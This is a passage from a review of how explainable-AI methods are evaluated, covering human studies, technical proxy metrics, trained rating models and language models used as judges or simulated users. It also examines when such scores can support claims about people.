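Long before researchers began comparing counterfactual metrics, they had found a technical score that conflicted with human judgement. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) studied topic models, which sort the words in a large collection of documents into themes, in *Reading Tea Leaves*. Developers usually compared these models by held-out likelihood, the probability a model gives to the words in documents not used to train it, and tended to assume that the themes would make sense to people.

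To test this, Chang and colleagues asked online workers to find an intruder from another topic among a topic's five most probable words. In the set "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people quickly pick out "apple" because the other words belong together. If a topic has no recognisable theme, people can only guess. In one topic that contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal" and "republican", seven of eight workers picked "taxis", although it was one of the topic's own words. In a second task, workers saw the beginning of a document with four topics and had to find the topic that did not belong to it.

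Chang and colleagues trained three types of topic model with 50, 100 or 150 topics on 8,447 newspaper articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. The correlated topic model had the best likelihood in three of the six comparisons and the best score on a related measure of prediction in five, but people generally found its topics the hardest to understand. Models with a higher likelihood tended to do worse on the word task. The researchers suggest that topics become less useful to people as they get more fine-grained.

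The results suggest that likelihood did not show which topics people would understand. They do not establish that a better fit makes topics less meaningful, because there were only nine models for each collection and, in the second task, the results for two of the three types of model barely changed with likelihood. They also do not establish that a simpler model is always easier to understand, because Chang and colleagues varied the number of topics and not how much people had to read.

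### Shorter rules and faster answers

Researchers who use size as a measure of interpretability make a more direct assumption about people. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) describes a framework in which a rule set counts as more interpretable if it has fewer and shorter rules with less overlap. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested similar properties in six experiments in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. The team included Doshi-Velez and Kim, who had said that experiments of this kind should come before functionally-grounded evaluation.

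Participants used sets of rules to work out which meals or medicines a computer would recommend to aliens. The recipients were aliens so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked whether a given one fitted the rules, or decided whether changing one fact would affect it. Lage and colleagues wrote the rules by hand to control their complexity. They varied the number of lines from 2 to 10, the number of terms in each output from 2 to 5, how often conditions were repeated, and how many new concepts the rules introduced. A concept here is a combination of conditions that people have to work out before applying a rule.

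| Addition to the rules | Extra time per answer, medicines | Extra time per answer, meals |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| One term in each output | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One new concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| One repetition of the conditions | 1.9 seconds (not significant) | 0.9 seconds (not significant) |

Going from 2 lines to 10 added about 8 or 9 seconds, while going from one new concept to five added about 24. The effect of new concepts was significant in both settings. The effects of lines and output terms were significant in only one setting after correction for multiple tests. The paper identifies that setting as the meals, but its p-values indicate the medicines. Repeated conditions, which the earlier framework penalised through its measure of overlap, had no clear effect on speed.

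Counting lines or words can also give a better simplicity score to the explanation that takes people longer to use. Lage and colleagues either defined each new concept on its own line and then referred to it by name, or wrote it out in full wherever it occurred. People answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the concepts were written out, even though this made the lines longer. With separate definitions, people may have lost time searching for them.

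None of the changes to the rules' complexity had a significant effect on accuracy after correction, but the design made such an effect hard to find. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first, so people could take longer over difficult rules instead of making more mistakes. They also excluded anyone who did badly on the practice questions, which left 367 of the 900 people recruited. With a strict time limit or less capable participants, complexity might have reduced accuracy as well.

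People rated rules with more lines, output terms and new concepts as harder to use, broadly in line with their response times. However, Lage and colleagues point out that online workers earn more per hour when they finish quickly, so they may have rated an explanation as easy because it saved them time.

### Fewer features and a visible model

Simplicity has a clearer effect on how well people predict a model's output, at least when they can see how the model works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. In the first three experiments, the model used either two or eight features. Some participants saw the weight it gave each feature, and others saw only its inputs and predictions. The predictions were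 the same in every version for nearly all the apartments, so differences in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first two experiments, people predicted the model's output best when it had two features and visible weights. They could reason that each bathroom added $350,000 and each square foot $1,000. But people who saw eight weights did worse than people who saw none. A technical metric that counted features would correctly rank the two models with visible weights, but it could not show that hiding the larger model's weights would help people predict its output.

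Helping people predict the model's output more accurately did not lead them to use it better. On ordinary apartments, the model's prices were more accurate than people's own estimates, so participants would have gained by following it more closely. Those who saw the simple, visible model stayed no closer to its predictions than those who saw the eight-feature model with hidden weights. The third experiment also found no significant difference between the two groups, this time in weight of advice, which measures how far people move from their first estimate toward the model's prediction after seeing it, as a share of the gap between the two. Someone who moves from $800,000 to $1,000,000 when the model predicts $1,200,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

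Visible weights could make it harder to notice the model's mistakes. The researchers included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overpriced because it ignored the mismatch. In the first two experiments, people who saw the weights corrected this price less than people who did not, and the number of features seemed to make little difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights no longer did worse.

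The fourth experiment tested this account with two-feature models only. Without a warning, people who saw the weights again corrected the model less. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the difference was no longer significant. This is consistent with people having overlooked the layout, but it does not establish that they did so because they had too much information, since the message would also have helped people who overlooked it for another reason. The result does show that a model can be easier to predict without being easier to correct, even when it has only two features and its weights are visible.

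## Scores built from human labels or simulated users

Researchers may score explanations by comparing a heat map with regions that doctors outlined, training a program to predict people's ratings, or asking a language model to play the user. Human judgement enters all three scores, directly or through training data, but the researchers do not test anyone with the explanations they are scoring. This makes the grounding level harder to name than for the sparsity of a counterfactual or the size of a rule set, which come from a formula alone and clearly involve no people.

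### Overlap with human annotations

Researchers compute overlap for text as they do for images, by comparing the words an explanation marks with the words a person marked as reasons for the label. For explanations written as sentences, researchers often count the words and phrases shared with a human explanation. Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022), in *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, warn that such counts can be unreasonably high when two texts use similar words but differ in meaning. For example, "the lump is benign" and "the lump is not benign" differ by one word.

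Annotators mark the evidence a person would use, which may not be the evidence the model used, so overlap with their marks measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers should evaluate plausibility and faithfulness separately and say which one they are evaluating. They describe a program that learns from human examples to write justifications for another model's decisions. Its justifications may be convincing, but they need not reflect how that model decided. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case when a judge relies on it in considering a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

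Jacovi and Goldberg also want tests of faithfulness to exclude human judgement. People who need an explanation do not already understand the model, so they cannot tell by looking whether the explanation is faithful, or supply the correct one for a method to match. Human labels show what the model should have done, but a good explanation method must also explain the model's mistakes. Baer and colleagues knew the correct explanation in their experiment only because they had built the AI to follow a known rule.

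The fact that an explanation helps people do a task does not prove that it is faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. A researcher who wants to claim that an explanation is both useful and faithful therefore needs evidence for each.

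Plausibility and faithfulness can also conflict. Suppose a hospital prints a watermark on scans from its cancer ward, and a model trained on them learns to predict cancer from the watermark. On one scan, radiologists have outlined a 200-pixel lesion, and the watermark covers 100 pixels in a corner.

| | Faithful heat map | Misleading heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels marked | 100, all on the watermark | 180, of which 160 are on the lesion |
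| Intersection over union with the lesion | 0 | 0.73 |
| Pointing game | Miss | Hit |
| Model's output for cancer after deleting the marked pixels | Falls from 0.95 to 0.10 | Stays at 0.95 |

A developer who chose between these maps by overlap would discard the one that reveals the fault and keep the one that would reassure a radiologist that the model had examined the lesion. *Sensible AI* (2022) discusses a similar case, in which a radiologist reads a saliency map from a model that relies on spurious correlations. Because people tend to settle for a plausible account, the radiologist might not try to interpret the map accurately.

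Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *The XAI alignment problem*, argue against making plausibility a goal, even for faithful explanations. A faithful explanation in an understandable form already makes the model transparent, so making it resemble a human explanation adds nothing. Doing so may also force the model to reason as people do and make it less accurate. A plausible heat map also explains little by itself. If it highlights part of a brain scan, the doctor has to recognise the bright tissue as tumour enhancement and recall that enhancement indicates a high-grade tumour. The doctor supplies this reasoning but may mistake it for the model's.

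They argue that people expect a reasonable explanation to accompany a correct decision, so if a method makes every explanation plausible, including those for wrong predictions, users will trust the model too much, or too little once they notice the mismatch. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that people ask for an explanation to understand a decision, not to be persuaded that it is correct.

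Jin and colleagues would still use plausibility as an intermediate step. Suppose the overlap for one method's heat maps averages 0.6 when the model is right and 0.2 when it is wrong, while another method's averages 0.6 in both cases. The second method has the higher overall average, but only the first gives users a reason to doubt wrong predictions. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how closely plausibility follows the quality of the model's decisions, or whether low plausibility reveals a bias. In the watermark example, the faithful map's score of 0 would be a useful warning. Jin and colleagues regard these calculations as preparation for studies with people.

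Their position paper reports no experiments, and its claim that pursuing plausibility is "always ineffective" for understanding goes further than the evidence. Kares and colleagues found that, for two of the three kinds of heat map they tested, people estimated a model's accuracy better when more of the map lay inside the box around the object. Plausibility may sometimes predict a human outcome even if it is a poor goal for developers.

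### Scores trained on human ratings

Schlegel and colleagues suggested replacing word counts with metrics that learn from people's judgements, but warned that such metrics might not work beyond their training data. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, built one for images, called the PASTA-score. They used 20 XAI methods to generate explanations for 1,000 images from four datasets. Most explanations were heat maps, and the rest were lists of concepts such as "wheel" or "headlight". Five people rated each of about 21,100 explanations on six questions, which gave 633,000 ratings.

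All of these ratings came from 24 people in India, aged 19 to 37, whom the researchers trained in deep learning and XAI. The ratings therefore describe the opinions of a small and unusually well-prepared group. Each person gave about 26,000 ratings on average, although the paper also says each person's task was 147 explanations, which would produce far fewer.

To compute the PASTA-score, a pretrained model for images and text converts an explanation into a list of numbers, and a small neural network uses them to predict the most common of the five ratings. Kazmierczak and colleagues tested the score on images and XAI methods left out of training. They measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It weights an error of two points four times as heavily as an error of one. The table compares the highest kappa among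 four versions of the score with the agreement between a single annotator and the most common rating.

| What people rated | PASTA-score | One annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Matches how I would explain the label | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Can be trusted | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Is easy to understand | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Many people could understand it | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| How much it changes when the image changes slightly | 0.18 | 0.85 |
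| How much it changes when the image changes a lot | 0.19 | 0.80 |

The annotators' figures are somewhat inflated, because each person's own rating helped determine the most common rating. Even so, the program is well behind a human rater on every question. It is best at predicting whether an explanation matches the annotator's own, which is close to the definition of plausibility, and much worse at predicting whether people find the explanation easy to understand. None of the six questions tests whether people understood the model.

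There is little evidence about how the PASTA-score performs on new data, because the held-out images came from the same four datasets and the same 24 people rated them. Kazmierczak and colleagues also compared its ranking of three heat-map methods with that of an earlier benchmark and described the rankings as consistent. Both ranked Guided Backpropagation last, but the benchmark ranked RISE well ahead of Grad-CAM (an error of 0.44 against 0.70), while the PASTA-score put Grad-CAM marginally ahead (3.15 against 3.11). The benchmark was a program that imitates the regions people mark, so this check did not involve new human ratings. Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge that the score may not generalise to other domains.

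Their data also raise a doubt about annotation overlap. Fifteen of the annotators drew boxes around the parts of an image that supported its label. Three of four simple measures, including a heat map's total intensity outside these boxes, correlated with ratings on the first four questions, but the total intensity inside the boxes did not. Total intensity is a cruder measure than intersection over union, but the result suggests that annotated regions may be an imperfect guide even to what the same people find plausible.

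The ratings barely correlated with faithfulness. Kazmierczak and colleagues measured faithfulness by altering images in four ways, and its correlations with the first four ratings were all between −0.05 and 0.11. Faithfulness metrics have their own problems, but a developer cannot assume that explanations people like are faithful. RISE builds heat maps by hiding random parts of an image. When the researchers selected its maps by predicted rating alone, the maps highlighted spurious areas and omitted others.

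Kazmierczak and colleagues also propose using the score to pick the best-liked of several explanations for each image. They report that this left average faithfulness about the same (0.063, against 0.058 across all methods). But an average can hide the cases that matter most. For the scan with the watermark, a program that predicts which heat map people will like could easily choose the misleading one.

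### Language models as judges

A language model can rate explanations without training on earlier ratings. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to rate explanations from five XAI methods on a scale of 1 to 7 for eight qualities, including clarity, actionability and faithfulness. They gave the model brief instructions to answer as a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.693 with human ratings from a study that recruited 48 people. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call this a strong association but do not treat the model's ratings as a direct substitute for human ones.

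The faithfulness ratings are the least convincing. The judge received the explanation, the name of the XAI method, the type of model and some details of the case, but it could not inspect the model or run it on altered inputs. The method accounted for about 87% of the variation in its faithfulness ratings. These ratings may therefore partly reflect each method's reputation in the judge's training data. The researchers checked two of the methods by removing features from the input, and the results had a correlation of only −0.127 with the judge's ratings.

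The same faithfulness ratings correlated strongly (up to 0.749) with how stable an explanation remained when the input changed slightly. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues note that this may partly reflect a general difference between the two methods, since SHAP was both more stable and more highly rated than LIME. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judges also applies here. A language model given only the explanation and a description of the case has no better basis than a person for judging whether the explanation is faithful. If its ratings agreed with people's, that would show only that the explanation was convincing.

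The instruction to play a particular user accounted for about 71% of the variation in ratings of simplicity. The language model therefore responds to the instruction, but real managers and end users may not differ in the same way. To find out, researchers would need to compare each simulated role with people who hold it. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) compared language models with 38 people, but these were mostly researchers and students, and at least 36 had a university degree, so agreement with them would not establish agreement with the general public.

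### Language models as simulated users

Researchers can give a language model the task a person would do with an explanation and measure how well it performs, instead of asking for its opinion of the explanation. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) did this in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, using adapted versions of five published human studies. They ran 14 models that accept both text and images and compared the results by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order.

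| What people did in the original study | Items compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare professionals edited training data to improve a model | 3 types of explanation | 0.57 |
| Learned from explanations to make predictions about blood alcohol | 3 conditions | 0.71 |
| Classified cases with or without AI advice | 3 conditions | 0.67 |
| Rated how likely they were to watch a recommended film | 6 types of explanation | 0.76 |
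| Rated their willingness to follow advice after a loan rejection | 200 plans | 0.51 |

The average over all five was 0.65. The last row is the correlation between how close a plan was to the applicant's current situation and how willing the language model said it was to follow the plan, so it does not measure agreement with people in the same way as the other rows. The original study found a moderate relationship of this kind in people. A correlation of 0.76 has the same direction but may be too strong, so a higher figure is not necessarily closer to the human result.

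The three rows with only three items are also less impressive than they look. Three items have six possible orders. One gives a correlation of 1, two give 0.5, two give −0.5 and one gives −1, so a random order has an even chance of a positive correlation. A correlation of 0.5, which GPT-5 scored in the model-improvement study, means that two neighbouring items have swapped places. These may be the best and second best, so a researcher who relied on the result to choose an explanation could choose the wrong one.

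A model's score in one study did not reliably predict its score in another. Claude 4.8 Opus reproduced the human order exactly for blood alcohol and for AI advice, but scored −0.50 on model improvement, as did Claude 4.6 Sonnet. GPT-5 mini had the highest overall average, at 0.88. Kenny and colleagues suggest trying several model families where possible.

They also explain how a language model could get the order right even when its scores are far from the human ones. Let μᵢ and μⱼ be people's average scores with explanations i and j, and let εᵢ and εⱼ be the amounts by which the language model's averages differ from them. The order is certain to survive if

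|εᵢ − εⱼ| < |μᵢ − μⱼ|

In the blood alcohol study, people were right 63.6% of the time after learning from counterfactuals and 59.0% of the time without explanations, a gap of 4.6 points. A language model that scored 20 points higher than people with counterfactuals and 22 points higher without explanations would get 83.6% and 81.0%, which would put the two conditions in the right order. If it scored 26 points higher than people without explanations, it would get 85.0% in that condition, and the order would be wrong.

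This condition explains why language models may do better at separating very different explanations than similar ones. But a researcher can check whether it holds only by knowing the human scores, which the simulation is meant to replace. Running the simulation more times does not solve the problem. Kenny and colleagues found that samples of 100 recovered 93.4% of the comparisons in each language model's own full results, but this measures the simulation's consistency, and its results can be consistent and still differ from people's.

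The language models sometimes received different materials from the people. In the model-improvement study, healthcare professionals used an interactive dashboard, while the language models received a screenshot and summaries of their earlier attempts. For the loan study, Kenny and colleagues used a different dataset because the original materials were unavailable. These changes make it harder to tell whether a disagreement comes from the language model or from the changed materials. Kenny and colleagues also treated the human rankings as fixed, so their margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the original studies. They expect their approach to complement user testing, "not to replace" it.

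Researchers score written descriptions of a model's internal parts with a method similar to forward simulation, using a language model in place of the human participant. The parts may be neurons, which are the individual units of a network, or sparse-autoencoder features, which are patterns of activity that a second network extracts from the first. The language model reads a description such as "responds to legal terms" and predicts how active the neuron or feature will be on different texts. The score measures how closely these predictions match the real activity. Unlike a judge's opinion, the predictions have a correct answer, but the score shows how useful the description is to that language model, not to a person.

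### Naming the grounding level

The usual labels can hide whether people took part in an evaluation. Jin and colleagues call plausibility a "human-grounded" concept, although they note that researchers more often measure it by using existing annotations than by asking people. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues use the same "human-centered" mark in a table for their framework and for evaluations with human participants. Kenny and colleagues use "purpose-grounded" for evaluations tied to a practical goal, whether the user is a person or a language model.

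A clearer rule would be to ask whether people responded to the explanations being evaluated. If they did not, the evaluation is functionally-grounded, and the declaration can also include the source of the human information. The wording below is a proposal based on Doshi-Velez and Kim's definitions, not an established standard.

| Score | Proposed declaration | Claim it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with annotations | Functionally-grounded, using human annotations | The explanations match what these annotators marked |
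| Predicted ratings | Functionally-grounded, using a model trained on human ratings | People like the original raters would probably prefer one group of explanations to another, if tests on similar data support the prediction |
| Language model's ratings | Functionally-grounded, using a language model as judge | This language model rates one explanation higher under these instructions |
| Language model's task performance | Functionally-grounded, using simulated users | This language model does the task better with one explanation, which is a reason to test that explanation with people first |
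| Predicted activity of neurons or features | Functionally-grounded, using a language model as reader | The description helps this language model predict the activity |

Only the second row allows a claim about people, and only about their preferences, not their understanding. A single project may need more than one declaration. Kazmierczak and colleagues ran a human-grounded evaluation when they asked 24 people to rate explanations, and a functionally-grounded one when they used the trained score to compare explanations that nobody had rated.

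## What it takes for a technical score to support a human claim

A technical score can support a claim about people once researchers have shown that it predicts what people do with the explanations. A metric that passes this test is a validated proxy, but only for the outcome, users and task in the test.

Suppose a bank wants to use the deletion score to choose explanations for its loan officers. Its researchers must first name a human outcome, such as the share of the model's wrong rejections that officers catch. They then give officers explanations with a wide range of deletion scores, keep everything else as similar as they can, and count how many wrong rejections the officers catch. If officers catch more with better-scoring explanations, the pattern may still hold only for the explanations tested. To check, the researchers use the score to predict which of several new explanation methods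 will help officers most, on a different loan model if possible, and then test the prediction with people.

Researchers also have to state the range in which the link between a technical score and a human outcome holds. Based on the experiments on rule sets by Lage and colleagues, such a statement could be that online workers using sets of 2 to 10 lines answer more slowly when the sets contain more new concepts. That result does not extend to sets of 40 lines or to accuracy.

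Moshkovitz and colleagues propose this kind of validation under the name "task-grounded objective evaluation". Researchers would test with people whether a property such as sparsity or stability matters for a given task, rather than assume it is always desirable. One example they cite is HIVE, in which overlap scores had almost no relationship with people's choices. Such a failed validation is still useful, because developers learn not to choose heat maps for that task by overlap. Moshkovitz and colleagues present validated metrics as a cheaper complement to human studies, not a replacement. They don't specify how many methods a validation needs or which human outcome it should use, and both choices can change the result.

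### How many methods a validation needs

A study with many participants may contain very little evidence about a metric. If 200 people each make 20 predictions with explanations from one of five methods, the researchers have 4,000 answers. But to test whether methods with better scores help people more, they have only five methods to compare. Recruiting more people would make each method's average more precise but would not increase the number of methods.

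Researchers often compare a metric's ranking of methods with the human ranking by Spearman's correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of methods. Five methods have 120 possible orders, all equally likely if the metric has nothing to do with the human results. One order matches the human ranking perfectly and one reverses it, so the two-sided p-value for perfect agreement is 2/120, or 0.017. If two neighbouring methods swap places, ρ is still 0.9, but four different orders give that value. Counting these, the perfect match and the equally extreme negative results, the p-value is 10/120, or 0.083. With five methods, only perfect agreement (or perfect reversal) is significant at the 5% level.

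| Methods compared | Possible orders | Smallest correlation significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | None |
| 4 | 24 | None |
| 5 | 120 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 0.65 |

Researchers can get more data points by comparing individual explanations, but this answers a different question. Imagine that two methods each produce three explanations with these results:

| | Scores | People who predict the model correctly |
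|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 60%, 65%, 70% |
| Method B | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 70%, 75%, 80% |

Within each method, higher scores are associated with better predictions. But Method A has the higher average score and the worse human results, and the correlation between score and human results across all six explanations is −0.38. A developer could use the score to choose among explanations from one method, but using it to choose between methods would lead them to the worse one.

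Validating a technical score as a proxy for human testing saves effort only if researchers then use the score repeatedly, for example to choose among thousands of settings. A validation that tests ten methods with 50 people each takes 500 participants, while comparing two methods directly takes 100.

### When the human outcome changes the answer

A metric can predict one human outcome and fail on another, so researchers have to choose the outcome that matters for the claim. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared two kinds of explanation on a simplified task and on actual decisions. Online workers saw 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. It explained its judgement either by showing four similar meals or by listing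 the main ingredients it had recognised.

In the simplified task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the other experiment, 102 people decided for themselves whether the meal was above the threshold. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations, 19 saw only the recommendation, and 18 had no AI.

| Outcome | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
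|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Trust in the AI when predicting it (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust in the AI when making decisions (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Both differences in trust were significant, but in opposite directions. In the decision experiment, people trusted and preferred the AI that listed ingredients, but they overruled its mistakes less often. A metric that perfectly predicted their trust would have favored the explanation that was worse for catching errors, while a metric validated against how well people predicted the AI's decisions would not have favored either.

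Buçinca and colleagues think the results differ because people who must predict the AI have to study its explanation, whereas people making their own decision can ignore it. They also asked 11 people to think aloud while making decisions. Eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the simplified task, and the researchers suggest that talking made them think harder about the explanations. But eight out of 11 is compatible with an even split (p = 0.23).

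Their title claims that simplified tasks can mislead. The evidence for this is stronger for ratings than for performance. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two explanations in either experiment, so the simplified task missed a difference in catching errors but did not contradict the overall result. The study compared only two kinds of explanation, though the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

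Even the decision experiment does not settle whether explanations are worth showing. People were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendation and 74% with explanations as well. In the simplified task, the AI was right 75% of the time. If it was equally accurate in the decision experiment, people who accepted every recommendation would have done about as well as those who read the explanations.

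### Moving closer to the real work

A study of experts doing a realistic task can still mislead if researchers measure the wrong outcome or simplify the conditions. Jesus and colleagues (2021) had three professional analysts review online purchases for fraud and attributed a significant gain in accuracy to the explanations. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) revised that experiment in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*.

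The earlier experiment used equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate purchases, while the revised one kept the actual fraud rate of 15%. Analysts could now refer a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague, as they did at work, and they reviewed 500 purchases in each condition instead of 200 or 300. Amarasinghe and colleagues also added two controls whose explanations listed random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

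They replaced accuracy as the main outcome with percent dollar regret, the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of the revenue from perfect ones. Under their assumptions about future business and penalties, approving a fraudulent purchase costs three times its value, rejecting a legitimate one costs 0.8 times its value, and approving a legitimate one earns four times its value. Perfect decisions on ten $100 purchases, one of them fraudulent, would earn $3,600. Two analysts who each make one mistake are both 90% accurate, but the one who approves the fraudulent purchase loses $300, a regret of 8.3%, while the one who rejects a legitimate purchase loses $80, a regret of 2.2%.

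| Information shown | Regret | Accuracy | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79 |
| Data and model's risk score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51 |
| The same with TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67 |
| The same with TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 66 |
| The same with LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 58 |
| The same with random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56 |
| The same with irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62 |

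The model's risk score made analysts faster and more accurate but did not clearly reduce regret. Adding real explanations did not significantly improve regret or accuracy, and two of the three methods slowed analysts by about 15 seconds. Analysts still reported being sure of their decisions more often with the real explanations. LIME had the highest accuracy and the worst regret of all the conditions. Neither difference from the risk score alone was significant, but the conflicting rankings show how a metric validated against accuracy could mislead a fraud team.

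The reason the two experiments disagree is less clear. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, and the new outcome measure cannot fully explain the disagreement because they found no gain in accuracy either. They used the same three analysts, who had gained experience since the first experiment. All three saw the conditions in the same order, with TreeSHAP the first of the explanations and the random and irrelevant features last, so they may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by then.

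A non-significant difference also does not prove that explanations had no effect. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations with Simulated User Studies* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reanalyses the analysts' decisions and reports 90% confidence intervals for regret of 6.8 to 11.2% with the risk score alone and 7.8 to 11.6% with TreeSHAP. These intervals are compatible with either a modest benefit or a modest harm from TreeSHAP.

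Other work also casts doubt on general-purpose explanations as decision aids. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others in which explanations did not significantly improve the decisions of people working with AI. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes an experiment on matching papers to reviewers, in which highlights from popular XAI methods made people more confident but worsened their decisions. Highlights designed for the task, which marked similar passages in the two documents, did better than no highlights. However, the participants stood in for real conference organisers and did a simplified version of the task.

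### Training a model to do the user's task

Researchers could run fewer of these expensive experiments if they first used a simulation to eliminate unpromising explanations. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) train a machine-learning model, called an agent, to perform the task that participants would be given. In forward simulation, for example, the agent receives inputs with their explanations and learns to predict the outputs of the model being explained. They train a separate agent for each kind of explanation, and one without explanations, then compare how well the agents do on new cases. Unlike the language models that Kenny and colleagues used as simulated users, these agents learn the task from labelled examples.

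Chen and colleagues compared agents with people on three tasks: forward simulation, telling whether raising a feature's value would raise the model's output, and detecting that someone had filled in missing training data with an average. They took the human results for forward simulation from an earlier study and recruited 20 online workers per condition for the other two tasks. Two explanation types are new here. Anchors gives a rule that is enough to produce the output, and a GAM is a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature. The table shows results for the agents that received the most data.

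| Task | Explanation | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Predict the effect of raising a feature | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Detect filled-in data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
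| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The agents identified the best explanation in the first two tasks and the best two in the third. A random ranking would get all of this right about once in 72 attempts (1/3 × 1/4 × 1/6). The agents showed that the best choice depends on the task. LIME was the most useful for predicting the effect of a change but much less useful than SHAP or GAM for detecting filled-in data. This is better evidence than most technical metrics have, although each task has too few conditions for even a perfect ranking to be statistically significant by itself.

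Small differences between agents did not predict differences between people. In the second task, agents scored higher with SHAP than with GAM, and higher with GAM than with no explanation. People's average scores were in the reverse order, though their differences were not significant. Chen and colleagues warn that only large differences between agents may also appear in people.

The agents measure how much useful information an explanation contains, not whether a person could extract it. An agent receives a feature attribution as a list of numbers, so it would do equally well if the features' names were the unreadable codes from the earlier loan example. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, calls it unrealistic to replace human evaluation with such simulations, partly because cognitive biases also affect people's decisions.

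Martin and colleagues tried the approach on the fraud data, training agents on 1,000 purchases and testing them on 500. They found no significant difference between the three explanation methods and the risk score alone, which matches the result with analysts. They regard this as initial evidence for the simulation, but it is weak because both studies had limited power to detect differences, and agents that had nothing in common with analysts could also have produced no significant result. The analysts' regret was lowest with the risk score alone, which ranked third of four for the agents. The agents also predicted analysts' decisions on individual purchases no better than the fraud model's own score did. Martin and colleagues still recommend the simulation for choosing which methods to test, but the case for using it that way would be stronger if it had predicted a difference that then appeared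 with analysts.

### What an ideal decision-maker can show

Before testing explanations, researchers can ask whether explanations could help with the task at all. Guo and colleagues address this with a decision-theoretic framework that specifies the possible actions, the unknown state of the world and a score for each combination of action and state. They then calculate the average score of an ideal decision-maker, who knows how the available information relates to the state and always chooses the action with the highest expected score.

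For the bank, the actions are to approve or reject, the state is whether the applicant would repay, and a correct decision scores 1. The figures below are invented.

| Decision-maker | Information | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Only that half of applicants would repay | 0.50 |
| Ideal | Only the officers' decisions without explanations | 0.70 |
| Ideal | The full application | 0.80 |
| Loan officers | Application and model's prediction | 0.70 |
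| Loan officers | Application, prediction and explanation | 0.73 |

Guo and colleagues define three values from such scores. The theoretic value of explanation is the ideal decision-maker's gain from seeing the application, here 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. The human-complementary value is the gain from information that the officers' own decisions do not contain, here 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10. The behavioural value is the officers' actual gain when they receive the explanation, here 0.73 − 0.70 = 0.03, and is the only one of the three that requires people to respond to an explanation.

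In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman quotes an earlier abstract of the paper that called the approach "functionally-grounded". The abstract seems to use the term to refer to an explanation's purpose, but Doshi-Velez and Kim use it for evaluations without people. Under their definition, the term fits the first two values but not the behavioural one.

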